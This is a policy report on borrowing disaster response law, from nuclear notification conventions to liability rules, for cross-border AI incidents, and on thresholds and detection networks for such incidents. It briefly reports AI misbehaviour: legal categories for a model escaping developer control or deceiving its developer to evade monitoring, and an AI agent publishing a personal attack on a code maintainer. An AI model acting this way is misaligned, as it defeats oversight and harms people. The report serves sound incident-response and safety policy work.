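# Mutual assistance between states for AI incidents, on the model of disaster response law

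## What mutual assistance is and why it is proposed for AI

Mutual assistance between states is help that one government gives another in an emergency, under rules that both accepted beforehand. A mutual assistance arrangement contains these rules, which cover how its members request, give and receive help. States have made such arrangements for earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. These arrangements, together with guidelines and national laws on foreign help after a disaster, make up disaster response law. During 2026 several research organisations argued that governments need something similar for AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or, on wider definitions, nearly causes it. No government has announced a mutual assistance treaty for AI incidents.

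The problems caused by a lack of rules for disaster aid are clearest at borders. *Introduction to International Disaster Law*, a lecture by Bookmiller (2025) for the UN's library of international law, describes a hypothetical country overwhelmed by a natural disaster. Offers of help pour in, and different parts of the government handle them in confusion. At some crossings, officials fear that ordinary customs and immigration checks will delay urgent aid, so they let in everything, including untrained volunteers, expired medicines and ballgowns as well as qualified rescuers and useful supplies. At other crossings, officials enforce every peacetime regulation and let nobody and nothing in. Bookmiller based the example on problems from real relief operations.

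The rules of disaster response law follow the order of an emergency. In the first step, notification, the affected state, where the harm occurs, or another state that has seen the danger first tells other governments or an international body that something has happened or is likely to. If the affected state cannot cope, it makes a request, the formal call for help that starts the agreed procedures. An assisting state then sends people and equipment, or helps from home. In return, the affected state owes the helpers facilitation, which means waiving or speeding up visas, customs duties, professional licences and other ordinary requirements that would keep them from arriving and working. The rules also settle who pays for the operation and who bears responder liability, the legal responsibility for damage that the helpers do, which is separate from the liability of whoever caused the emergency.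 Some agreements include a hold-harmless clause, in which the state receiving help promises to bear claims that would otherwise fall on the helpers.

Unlike an earthquake, an AI incident involves a source state, where the system runs or where its developer or operator is based. Hospitals in one country could fail because a model malfunctions while running in a second country under the control of a company in a third. Nuclear accidents are a closer parallel, since the reactor may be in another country. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a similar cross-border problem in July 2024, although AI played no part in it. The update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks in many countries at once. CrowdStrike, an American firm, had to withdraw it, and many of the crashed computers then had to be restarted by someone on site. The help that mattered therefore came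 partly from a single company working remotely and partly from ordinary technicians on site.

### The instruments that serve as models

Bookmiller traces foreign aid after natural disasters back to the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, but the first general treaty on the subject dates from 1927. Giovanni Ciraolo, an Italian Red Cross official who had seen the inadequate response to the Messina earthquake of 1908, campaigned for it. The treaty created an International Relief Union and took effect in 1932, but it came to nothing. Governments' tendency to regard disasters at home as their own affair has stood in the way of a successor ever since. When the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) surveyed the results in the early 2000s, it found relief workers struggling to get visas, move money and reach victims. It also found that most national officials did not know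 what instruments already existed or what these allowed them to do.

Some of these instruments are treaties and some are guidelines. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and if one breaks it, the others can demand that it put the breach right. Bookmiller complains that nearly all the global disaster treaties have too few members. That is too harsh on the nuclear conventions, which have well over a hundred parties each, and on the World Health Organization's health regulations, which bind almost every state. Guidelines bind nobody, but Bookmiller calls such soft law the "beating heart" of the field. They take effect when governments write their model rules into their own statutes, which bind officials such as those at airports.

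Both nuclear conventions date from September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn others when an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border in quantities that matter for safety. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency allows a state to ask other members or the International Atomic Energy Agency for help, whether or not the accident began on its own territory.

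The Tampere Convention of 1998 covers telecommunications equipment rather than a particular type of hazard. Rescue teams depend on radios and satellite terminals, which many governments license strictly and stop at customs, so the convention's members commit to reducing those obstacles for relief work. Of the assistance treaties, it comes closest to covering help in the form of information technology.

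The IFRC's 2007 guidelines on international disaster relief are the most influential of the non-binding texts. They offer template rules for starting assistance, dividing responsibilities between hosts and helpers, and admitting relief workers and goods. By Bookmiller's count, at least 22 General Assembly resolutions have cited them, and they have guided national legislation in nearly 40 countries.

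The EU Civil Protection Mechanism is already in operation and has a legal basis in the EU's founding treaties. A coordination centre in Brussels receives requests for help, passes them to the participating states and matches them with offers. The EU pays part of the cost of transporting the help.

In 2016, the International Law Commission, the UN's body of jurists for developing international law, adopted 18 draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters. The articles leave the affected state in charge of relief on its territory, but require it to seek outside help when its own capacity runs out and forbid it to refuse offers arbitrarily. They give little detail on how to let that help in. Bookmiller reports that many observers want the kind of practical detail found in the IFRC guidelines.

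### The general treaty under negotiation

States are now trying to turn those draft articles into a treaty. The Commission recommended a convention in 2016, and the General Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee discussed the idea on and off for eight years. Bookmiller attributes the eventual progress to the COVID-19 pandemic, worry about climate change and a core group of supportive states. According to the United Nations chronology, the Assembly resolved in resolution 79/128 of 4 December 2024 to conclude a legally binding instrument by the end of 2027. In resolution 80/169 of 15 December 2025, it called a conference of plenipotentiaries, delegates with authority to agree a treaty text for their governments.

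Governments had until the end of 2025 to propose amendments. The federation drew up its own list, based partly on the 2007 guidelines, and its proposals would bring some of the missing practical detail into binding law (IFRC, 2026). A working group reviewed the amendments proposed in the second week of April 2026 and set a second deadline, according to the Platform on Disaster Displacement (2026), a state-led initiative on people displaced by disasters. The Secretariat would then finish a consolidated text and send it to a preparatory committee, according to the United Nations transcript of the April session.

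That committee met in New York from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations, its largely procedural job was to pass the consolidated text on to the conference, discuss the rules of procedure and decide which outside groups could attend. UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk reduction office, had expected it to finalise the negotiating text as well. The papers before it included draft rules of procedure and a draft final act (United Nations, 2026). Syria's state news agency reported that the country was joining the talks for the first time (Alzuhairi, 2026, *Syria joins UN talks on landmark disaster protection convention*). The Red Cross federation launched a public campaign for the treaty at a press conference that week, with astronauts as the campaign's faces (United Nations, 2026, *IFRC Disaster Research and Campaign Launch*).

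The conference runs from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if delegates need them. The Assembly had chosen Manila, but the United Nations has since announced that the conference will not take place there. The UN events calendar lists Bangkok for the same dates without naming an event, so Bangkok is probably the new venue.

If the negotiation succeeds, an AI arrangement could borrow from a text that most governments had recently debated line by line. Bookmiller expects the hardest bargaining to be over the duty to seek outside help and the duty not to refuse it arbitrarily. States that resist those duties after a flood are unlikely to accept them after the failure of a commercially or militarily sensitive AI system.

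### Who has proposed the same for AI

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has made this case most consistently, beginning with a closed-door session on AI incidents in Athens in 2025. In its report on the session, The Future Society (2026) cites, among other cases, the autonomous espionage campaigns that state-sponsored hackers began to run with AI tools in late 2025, and calls on governments to strengthen their existing institutions so that they can detect and investigate incidents before they become crises. In March 2026 it urged Canada to bring AI agents into its emergency management system, and in May it proposed shared infrastructure through which governments, international bodies and AI companies would jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. That proposal has six pillars, according to *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, a notice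 from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, with which one of the proposal's co-authors is affiliated. By October the organisation had reduced its message to two needs: governments should be able to detect and handle incidents at home, and they should have dedicated channels for warning one another and sharing what they know about prevention. Its proposals emphasise warning and readiness more than sending help.

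*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London foreign affairs institute Chatham House, goes further towards a legal instrument but starts from a much gloomier premise, that binding coordination on frontier AI is close to impossible in present conditions. The United States does not want to constrain its own industry. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Wilkinson and colleagues expect that only a crisis will make inaction worse for states than cooperation, but they do not expect a crisis to produce good rules by itself. They conclude from the 2008 financial crash, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19 that governance after a crisis works best when it can draw on institutions, expertise and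 monitoring that already exist.

So they want the preparation done now. They recommend "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks that already prohibit unacceptable AI risks and that states could adopt quickly when needed. They would give formal crisis mandates to AI safety or security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. They also call for shutdown protocols, tools for distributing patches, diplomatic back-channels and better information-sharing between companies and governments.

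This plan departs from disaster law on one point. Chatham House would have the drafters put off enforcement, limits on sovereignty and burden-sharing until states approve the text and bring it into force, because drafting is easier when nobody has to commit money. Nuclear history gives this some support. The International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance and accident reporting in 1984 and 1985, which is one reason two conventions could follow Chernobyl within five months. But those conventions came too late for Chernobyl itself. A draft prepared in advance speeds up the law that follows an incident, but during the incident it does not provide what a mutual assistance arrangement is for, which is to give officials the power to admit foreign teams and to protect helpers from lawsuits.

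In a 2026 essay, an aid worker with five years in emergency response borrowed from disaster relief more directly than either organisation did. The model was the cluster system, which the UN and its partners set up after the confused response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Under that system, each sector, such as shelter, health or telecommunications, has a lead agency named in advance. For AI, the essay recommended national contact points on call around the clock, a review of emergency powers, standard incident reports, regular drills, and a coordinating body that the major powers trust. It also acknowledged that AI fits the model badly in some ways, because harm can spread in minutes, the early signs may look like an ordinary outage, and a few companies supply so many users that one fault can affect many countries at once. The essay covers how to organise a response, but not visas, costs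 or liability.

### The case for the template, in seven premises

The proposals draw on different parts of disaster law, and none of their headline recommendations covers the whole sequence from notification through request and entry to cost and liability. A case for borrowing the whole sequence would rest on seven claims. These are reconstructed from the assumptions behind the disaster instruments and the recommendations in the AI proposals, and no proponent has made the case in this form.

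1. A shared threshold can pick out the events. Members must be able to agree in advance which AI incidents are grave enough to set the arrangement going. The nuclear conventions can lean on radiation, which instruments measure; AI harm has no common unit.
2. Governments or companies detect these events and report them in time. Here a mutual assistance arrangement depends on shared detection, meaning monitoring whose data or alerts several states pool so that one can learn of a danger another has seen.
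3. The harmed state can ask for help, and those it asks can give it. Any well-equipped neighbour can dig people out of rubble. With a failing AI model, the useful knowledge and the off switch may belong to one company.
4. States can keep help ready and coordinate it. This takes trained people, tools that work on systems they did not build, and an office that matches requests with offers.
5. Legal barriers cause delay, and states can lift them beforehand. For a rescue team the barriers are mostly at the frontier. For an investigator working remotely they are more likely to be data protection, trade secrets and the criminal law on access to computers.
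6. States can allocate risk and cost beforehand. Helpers who fear a lawsuit or an unpaid bill may hesitate, and an agreed rule removes that reason for hesitating.
7. Agreements made beforehand get used. The International Relief Union is a warning here, and so is a framework convention on civil defence assistance from 2000 which, on Bookmiller's account, never gained real traction.

The case for mutual assistance would partly hold even if some of these premises were false. If help for AI incidents is delivered over networks, the rules on customs and visas lose most of their use, but states would still want rules on who may ask for help and who pays for it. The case would be much weaker if nobody outside the developer could do anything useful, because an agreement among governments would then help only as far as the source state had power over the company. Early warning depends least on these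 premises. A government that learns early of a dangerous system can disconnect its own hospitals from it without outside help. This requires only a threshold for reporting, a way to detect incidents, and a neighbour that keeps its promise to report them.

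## Which events would count

A threshold for AI incidents would determine when members' obligations begin and end, as the definition of "disaster" does in disaster treaties. In *The International Legal Framework for Disaster Response and Recovery Activities*, Sommario (2026) surveyed treaties and guidelines and found that each words its definition differently. Most of the definitions combine some of five elements: the origin of the danger, the scale of the harm, what the treaty protects, whether the danger must have already struck or may only be a threat, and whether the affected state is unable to cope alone.

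### How disaster treaties define their subject

Some treaties restrict the origin of the events they cover so tightly that no AI incident could qualify. A 1999 agreement among Caribbean states covers damage from natural phenomena, including hurricanes, epidemics and drought. The early-notification convention for nuclear accidents covers only human activity and does not define disaster. It applies to a physical event, an accident that releases radioactive material or is likely to, and treats that event as serious in itself. An AI arrangement could do the same if states could identify an AI event as unmistakable as a radioactive release.

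Disaster assistance agreements mostly describe the required scale of an event in words rather than figures. A 2001 agreement on emergency planning in south-eastern Europe covers destruction that could "seriously endanger" public health, safety and welfare. A 1998 Black Sea agreement requires "significant" damage, but it counts social, economic and cultural damage as well as physical damage, so it would cover many more AI incidents than a test based on deaths. Denmark and Germany agreed in 1985 to help each other when an event harms or threatens the life or health of many people, so either can request help before the harm occurs.

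The Caribbean agreement also requires that the damage exceed what local responders can handle. After an earthquake, a state lacks capacity when it runs out of rescuers, hospital beds or money. But a rich state with hundreds of skilled engineers could still be helpless against a malfunctioning AI model on servers abroad, because it has no access to them. Almost any AI incident that originates in another state would therefore meet a capacity test, so the test would do little to separate grave cases from minor ones.

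Article 3 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) sets a higher bar than most definitions. It defines a disaster as a "calamitous event or series of events" that kills many people, causes severe suffering and distress, drives large numbers from their homes, or does "material or environmental damage" on a large scale. The harm must also reach the point of "seriously disrupting the functioning of society". The origin does not matter, and the Commission's commentary extends the definition to slow events such as drought and to frequent small ones such as local floods. Delegates to the 2027 treaty conference will start from this wording and may change it.

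A model failure that shut down hospitals across a country and killed patients would meet every part of this definition. A failure that froze a country's payments for a week might not, because it could stop ordinary life without killing anyone, and it is doubtful whether blocked transactions are "material" damage. Anyone adapting the article for AI would probably have to add the loss of essential services explicitly.

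### What the AI laws count

The term "AI incident" has no settled definition either. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, also includes alleged harms and near-harms. Two laws go further by requiring reports of the incidents they define.

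Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the definition probably stands. The main changes concern compliance deadlines and supervisors' powers, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, and the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) also lists two new prohibited practices.

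California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, uses the term "critical safety incident". It applies only to frontier models, meaning broad, general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, gives four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
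- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Harm follows when a "catastrophic risk" comes true. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.
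- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The bill's figure was 100 deaths when the California Assembly analysed it in July 2025, and legislators cut it to 50 before passage. The statute requires a state department to recommend updates to the definition of "frontier model" every year from 2027, but does not list the definition of an incident for review. Developers can choose whether to report incidents with smaller models, however many people those incidents kill.

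| Element | Law Commission, draft article 3 | EU AI Act, serious incident | SB 53, critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Any, natural or human | An AI system | A model above 10^26 training operations |
| Scale of harm | Mass harm that seriously disrupts society | One death, or "serious" harm of another kind | One injury after weight theft or loss of control; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion for a catastrophic risk |
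| What it protects | Life, freedom from great suffering, homes, property, environment | Life, health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | Life, bodily safety, property |
| Is a threat enough? | No | No, though a breach of rights law needs no further harm | Only when a model deceives its developer |
| Must national capacity fail? | No | No | No |

Legislators wrote both AI definitions to make companies report to a regulator. One death is a sensible threshold for reporting to a regulator but too low for mobilising foreign governments. The European wording leaves room for doubt even about what companies must report. In September 2026 OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). By late November the European Commission was questioning both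 OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If a leading company and its regulator can be unsure what counts as a serious incident, two governments with opposed interests will find it even harder to agree.

### An eight-step test for calling in other countries

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at an international threshold. It compares the European and Californian rules with practice in health, finance, nuclear safety and cybersecurity, and reduces 27 candidate criteria to eight. An assessor applies these in order and reaches one of three results: *escalate*, which triggers an international response; *alert*, which sends information or support; or *discard*.

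1. Was AI a cause? The assessor records high, medium or low confidence. A disputed case stays in the process while someone investigates.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude defence and national security. The written rule here excludes nothing.
3. Does the event belong to a short list that needs no proof of harm? The list has three entries: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of the weights of a dangerous model when nobody has confirmed containment; and a developer that cannot confirm it is able to correct or stop its system. Any of them means escalation at once.
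4. Is the event part of a pattern? Events with a common root cause count as one, with their harms added together, if they fall close enough in time. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for similar uses or victims, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has harm in any of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or privacy, reached level four ("severe") or five ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
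6. Is the harm crossing borders? Confirmed harm in two jurisdictions means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across a border, if containing it takes action abroad or nobody can undo it. Other spread across borders earns an alert.
7. Has the incident, though contained, done permanent damage whose consequences reach other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that would have reached level four or five, through a fault that other systems may share? If so, alert. Everything left over is discarded.

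In the seventh step, Gomez and colleagues use D for the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). The assessor estimates D for four questions: whether someone can halt the harmful process, whether the responsible party can regain control, whether engineers can restore the technical state, and whether society can return to its earlier condition. If control is permanently lost, D is 1 for the questions that follow. Total impairment is I = (C × N × D) + C_r, where C is the cost per affected person or organisation, N is the number affected and C_r is the cost of reaching a new workable state. Hardly anyone knows these values on the first day, so the decision uses only the worst-case estimate of D, which the assessor revises later.

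Starting from the worst case is reasonable when a mistake cannot be undone, but it makes many AI incidents look permanent at first. The fourth question is also partly political, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, because a rich country may think recovery is feasible where a poor one does not.

They tried the test on ten recorded incidents. Five called for escalation: an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code against several countries; the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian military intelligence campaign of fake news; and the same network's effort to plant disinformation in AI training data. Two called for an alert. In one, security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, containing about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI agent published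 a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

The remaining three were discarded, and each shows a weakness in the test. In November 2025 Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison made from castor beans. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that an AI tool had helped. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case at the first step, which is hard to reconcile with their own rule that an unclear cause should keep a case open. Investigators and the AI company would hold the suspect's chat history with any AI system, which could settle the matter. If AI help had been confirmed, the same plot would have gone straight to escalation at the third step. They ask whether the test needs a "hold for investigation" result, and this case suggests that it does, because evidence of AI help could emerge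 months after a plot is discarded.

The military case concerns Lavender and The Gospel, systems that the Israeli army reportedly used to choose targets in Gaza. Critics allege that officers spent about 20 seconds on each of some 37,000 targets and that mass civilian casualties followed; the army disputes this. By the trial's estimate, it was the gravest of the ten incidents. It was excluded at the second step because it was military, although the written rule excludes no field. Gomez and colleagues suggest a "refer out" path that would pass such cases to other bodies and keep a record of them. In the third case, OpenAI's systems flagged a user's violent conversations. The company closed the account but did not alert the police, and the user later carried out a school shooting in British Columbia. The test did not cover this case because AI was a missed chance to detect the attacker, not a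 cause of the attack.

### Why grave incidents slip through

Gomez and colleagues argue that the triggers in existing law miss serious events. Some of the wording is too legalistic to apply quickly. Before an official can decide that an AI system has infringed a fundamental-rights obligation, someone has to work out which obligations apply and what would breach them. They recommend that regulators agree on measurable proxies in advance. Two deeper faults are easiest to see in particular cases. The triggers require confirmed harm, and they tend to assess events one at a time.

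At the peak in January 2026, users of Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images of real people an hour, some of them of children. A single image might score two or three on the five-level scale. SB 53 would not cover the wave, because nobody suffered a bodily injury and its figures apply to a "single incident". A European regulator might find a breach of rights law, but the Act contains no rule for adding small incidents together. The fourth step of the Gomez test does add them, but the paper gives two accounts of the result. In one, the combined severity is four or five, which is enough to escalate. In the other it is three, and the case escalates only because it had reached at least twelve jurisdictions. If one team can score the same event both above and below the severity threshold, officials from rival governments will surely disagree about scores too. The scale also gave no extra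 weight to the child victims.

Under the Law Commission's article, the images would be a "series of events" and arguably a cause of great distress, but they did not seriously disrupt the functioning of society. Excluding them is probably right for mutual assistance. One company group both generated the pictures and ran X, the network that spread them, so the situation called for an order to that group, and foreign emergency teams would have had nothing to do. Legislators have since turned to regulation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps in June 2026 as part of the package that amended the Act, and the new prohibitions have applied since 2 December.

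Psychological harm from chatbots has no start date, and because people use these products everywhere, it always meets the cross-border requirement. A government could therefore declare an emergency on any day of the year, which would make the declaration meaningless. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly half a million people, show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000. Neither figure proves that a chatbot caused harm, and it is usually impossible to tell whether a given person would have fallen ill anyway.

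Gomez and colleagues propose a solution from banking. Banks expect some fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses fall outside the expected range. For chatbots, the trigger would be a rise above an agreed baseline. If OpenAI's rate went from 0.07 to 0.10 per cent, about 200,000 more people a week would show these signs. Governments treat drought, which the Law Commission's definition also covers, in a similar way. Dry weather is normal, and the emergency is a departure from the usual. But states have rainfall records going back generations, while each chatbot company defines and measures the harm in its own way. A treaty would first need a common measure, which will take some time to develop.

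The theft of model weights is the reverse case, a single event with no visible victim. Under SB 53 it becomes a critical safety incident only once somebody dies or is injured, a condition that legislators added late, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The developer may know within hours that a copy is gone and never learn what the thief did with it. By the time someone is hurt, there may be many more copies, and nobody can recall them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models handles this better because its reporting timetable covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights.

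Disaster law has good precedents for acting before harm occurs. The nuclear convention covers an accident from which a release is merely likely. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, governments must report any case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new human influenza strain, however mild the outbreak looks. The third step of the Gomez test copies this method. The Future Society's "red lines" are similar limits, which define unacceptable risk in theory and can be redrawn using records of real incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would instead let the developer's own claims set the threshold. A developer would write a "national security case" before release, and any event that weakened a claim in it would be a reportable incident. This would catch stolen model weights at once, but a cautious developer would report more than a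 careless one, and the same event might count in one country and not in another. A short common list suits a treaty better, so long as members revise it as models change.

### When a state may be behind the incident

Many disaster instruments exclude armed conflict, and the Red Cross federation's 2007 guidelines do so expressly. According to Sommario, this is because relief during fighting raises different practical problems, and because international humanitarian law, the law of war, already regulates such relief and takes priority as the more specific body of rules.

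Most AI-enabled attacks by states would not trigger this exclusion. The espionage campaign against several countries was hostile, but espionage in peacetime is not armed conflict. In the trial it escalated on severity alone, because it had compromised critical infrastructure. An attack as destructive as a bombing could trigger the exclusion, and foreign technicians repairing the victim's networks might then appear to be taking sides. In many cases between these extremes, nobody knows who carried out the attack. Gomez and colleagues left the attacker's intention out of their test because assessors can seldom establish it in the first hours, and because the health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

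An AI arrangement should follow the health rule and judge events by their effects. It should exclude only armed conflict. The AI Act excludes systems that governments use for military, defence or national security purposes, which may be workable in a law about products. In a mutual assistance treaty, the same exclusion would let a government escape its duties by classifying a system, and it would leave a neighbouring state's civilians without help if a military model damaged their hospitals in peacetime. The Gaza case is a weaker argument for including military systems than its severity suggests. A belligerent was using the tools on purpose, in a war already covered by humanitarian law, and a request for technical help would not have stopped it.

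Suspicion would still change how members behave. The country the victim suspects may also be the source state, whose help the victim most needs. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum essay, recommends that governments that find a plausible foreign link open a technical channel, agreed in advance, before accusing anyone in public. They could use it to trade limited evidence and learn whether they are dealing with an accident. A threshold that required identifying the culprit first would close that channel in the hours when it is most useful.

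### Letting the request decide

Some disaster treaties let the state that needs help decide which events count. The Inter-American convention of 1991 on disaster assistance applies whenever one member state helps another at its request, unless they agree otherwise. Argentina and Chile went further in 1997 and defined a disaster as "any event so described by the Party requiring assistance". Under an AI treaty that took this approach, states would not have to agree on a scale for AI harm, because the affected state would decide when an incident was bad enough to ask for help, and the states it asked could decline.

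This reply largely succeeds for sending help. A government whose hospitals are failing has no reason to wait while officials debate whether to rate the severity three or four. It can ask for help before it knows whether AI was the cause, so cases like the ricin plot would not be discarded too early. Frivolous requests are less of a danger than they seem, because asking for help reveals weakness.

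If an affected state can define an incident as it likes, other states will not readily bind themselves to respond, or to suspend their privacy and computer-crime laws for foreign investigators. A looser definition is therefore likely to mean weaker duties. Relying on a request from the affected state also delays help in some of the worst cases. When thieves take the weights of a dangerous model, no state has been affected yet, and the countries at risk cannot request help with a theft they have not heard of.

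An arrangement could use one trigger for requesting help and another for notification. A member could request help for any event it considers grave, and others would be free to refuse. The state where an incident originated would have to report any event on a short list, even if no one asked. The list would include at least the theft of a dangerous model's weights and a system that its developer cannot stop.

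## Shared detection

An agreed threshold is useful only if somebody notices the events that cross it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested their criteria in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* and found that the criteria depend on infrastructure that includes agreed definitions and data. States have built much of that infrastructure together for earthquakes, epidemics and radiation.

Notification depends on the government that knows of an event deciding to tell other states. Shared detection, in which states pool their monitoring, can reveal the event while that government keeps quiet, or before it knows anything itself. The world learned of Chernobyl in roughly this way. On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The engineers ruled out a leak at their own plant, Sweden asked Moscow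 for an explanation, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. The wind happened to blow towards a country with good instruments. A shared network spreads instruments across countries, which makes discovery less dependent on this kind of luck.

### Four networks and how they work

The International Radiation Monitoring Information System (IRMIS), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched in 2016, collects readings from stations that belong to national agencies, including those run by the US Environmental Protection Agency and Canada's government. According to the IAEA, countries voluntarily send routine dose rates from fixed stations and add emergency measurements when they think it necessary. A map compares the readings with the levels at which responders should act to protect people. IRMIS helps officials judge how far a radioactive release has spread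 once they have some reason to look, but the IAEA describes it as "not an early warning system".

The agency named 50 contributing countries when Georgia joined in 2024. China, India, South Korea and Pakistan, which all run nuclear power plants, were not on the list, and neither was Iran. Even so, after American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency was able to report normal radiation levels in the Gulf using data from countries in the region, according to Counter-IED Report's reprint of the agency's updates. A government cannot stop its neighbours from measuring the air that drifts over the border, but it can cut off data from its own territory. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations stopped transmitting to a separate network run by the nuclear test-ban organisation in Vienna.

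The Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system on 26 December 2004. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii located the earthquake off Sumatra within minutes, but it had almost no sea-level gauges in that ocean and no list of officials to call. About 230,000 people died, tens of thousands of them in countries that the wave took around two hours to reach. States around the ocean then built a warning system under UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission. Seismometers detect an earthquake, and coastal gauges and pressure sensors on the sea floor show whether it has caused a tsunami. Centres in Australia, India and Indonesia calculate the likely wave heights and arrival times and send them to a national centre in each member state. That national centre alone decides whether to warn the public, so poor countries get good forecasts without a foreign body ordering evacuations.

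The World Health Organization (WHO) screens for outbreaks without instruments, using software that gathers news reports, official websites and social media posts in many languages. Analysts look through these for anything unusual, and when they find something, WHO asks the government concerned to verify it. If the government will not cooperate and the danger is great enough, the International Health Regulations let WHO share its information with other states. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority, and the screening platform picked up a second report of the same cluster. WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received some on 3 January. The screening was quick, but it could not provide information the local authority had left out, including whether the disease spread between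 people.

The EU is adding a network for cyberattacks. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, national cyber hubs from at least three member states can form a cross-border hub and must exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and near misses. A hub that learns of a possible large-scale incident must alert other member states and the European Commission. When the Commission proposed the act in 2023, the EU had already chosen three consortia, with public bodies from 17 member states and Iceland. It is unclear whether any of them exchanges live alerts yet, so this model has no track record.

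| | Radiation (IRMIS) | Indian Ocean tsunamis | Disease outbreaks (WHO screening) | EU cross-border cyber hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the sensors? | National radiation agencies | Mostly the governments of the region | Nobody in the system; newspapers, websites and social media supply the signals | National hubs and the bodies whose networks they watch |
| Who sees the data? | Authorised users in IAEA member states and international organisations | The three forecasting centres and the national centres | WHO analysts and national health officials with access | Members of the hub, and others when an incident is large |
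| Who issues the warning? | Each government, for its own public | Each government, on the advice of the forecasting centres | WHO to other states; each government to its own public | The hub to governments and the Commission |
| Who pays? | Each country for its stations; the IAEA for the platform | Each country for its instruments; Australia, India and Indonesia for the forecasts | WHO's members and donors; Germany put up the first $100 million for the Berlin centre that runs the platform | The EU, up to 75 per cent of equipment and half of running costs; members pay the rest |

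Funding is a common weakness of detection systems. Indonesia's deep-sea buoys had been out of service for about six years when an earthquake and tsunami struck Palu in 2018. The buoys would probably not have saved anyone there, because the wave arrived within minutes, but the neglect shows how hard it is to keep paying for a sensor that detects nothing most years.

### What an AI network would measure

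Because AI harm has no unit like a radiation dose, an AI network could not follow IRMIS closely. It would look more like WHO's screening, in which people search untidy reports for signs of anything unusual. The methods are still unsettled, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international agenda for AI safety research, includes monitoring of the AI ecosystem among its priorities. For now, the available evidence consists of press reports of harm, results of tests on models, and developers' records of what users and AI agents did.

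The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the closest thing to a global network, and it relies on news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. They also classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, about ten and about thirty. It does not verify the articles, and it acknowledges that the monitor probably catches only a subset of what happens. A procedure for outsiders to submit incidents is still in development.

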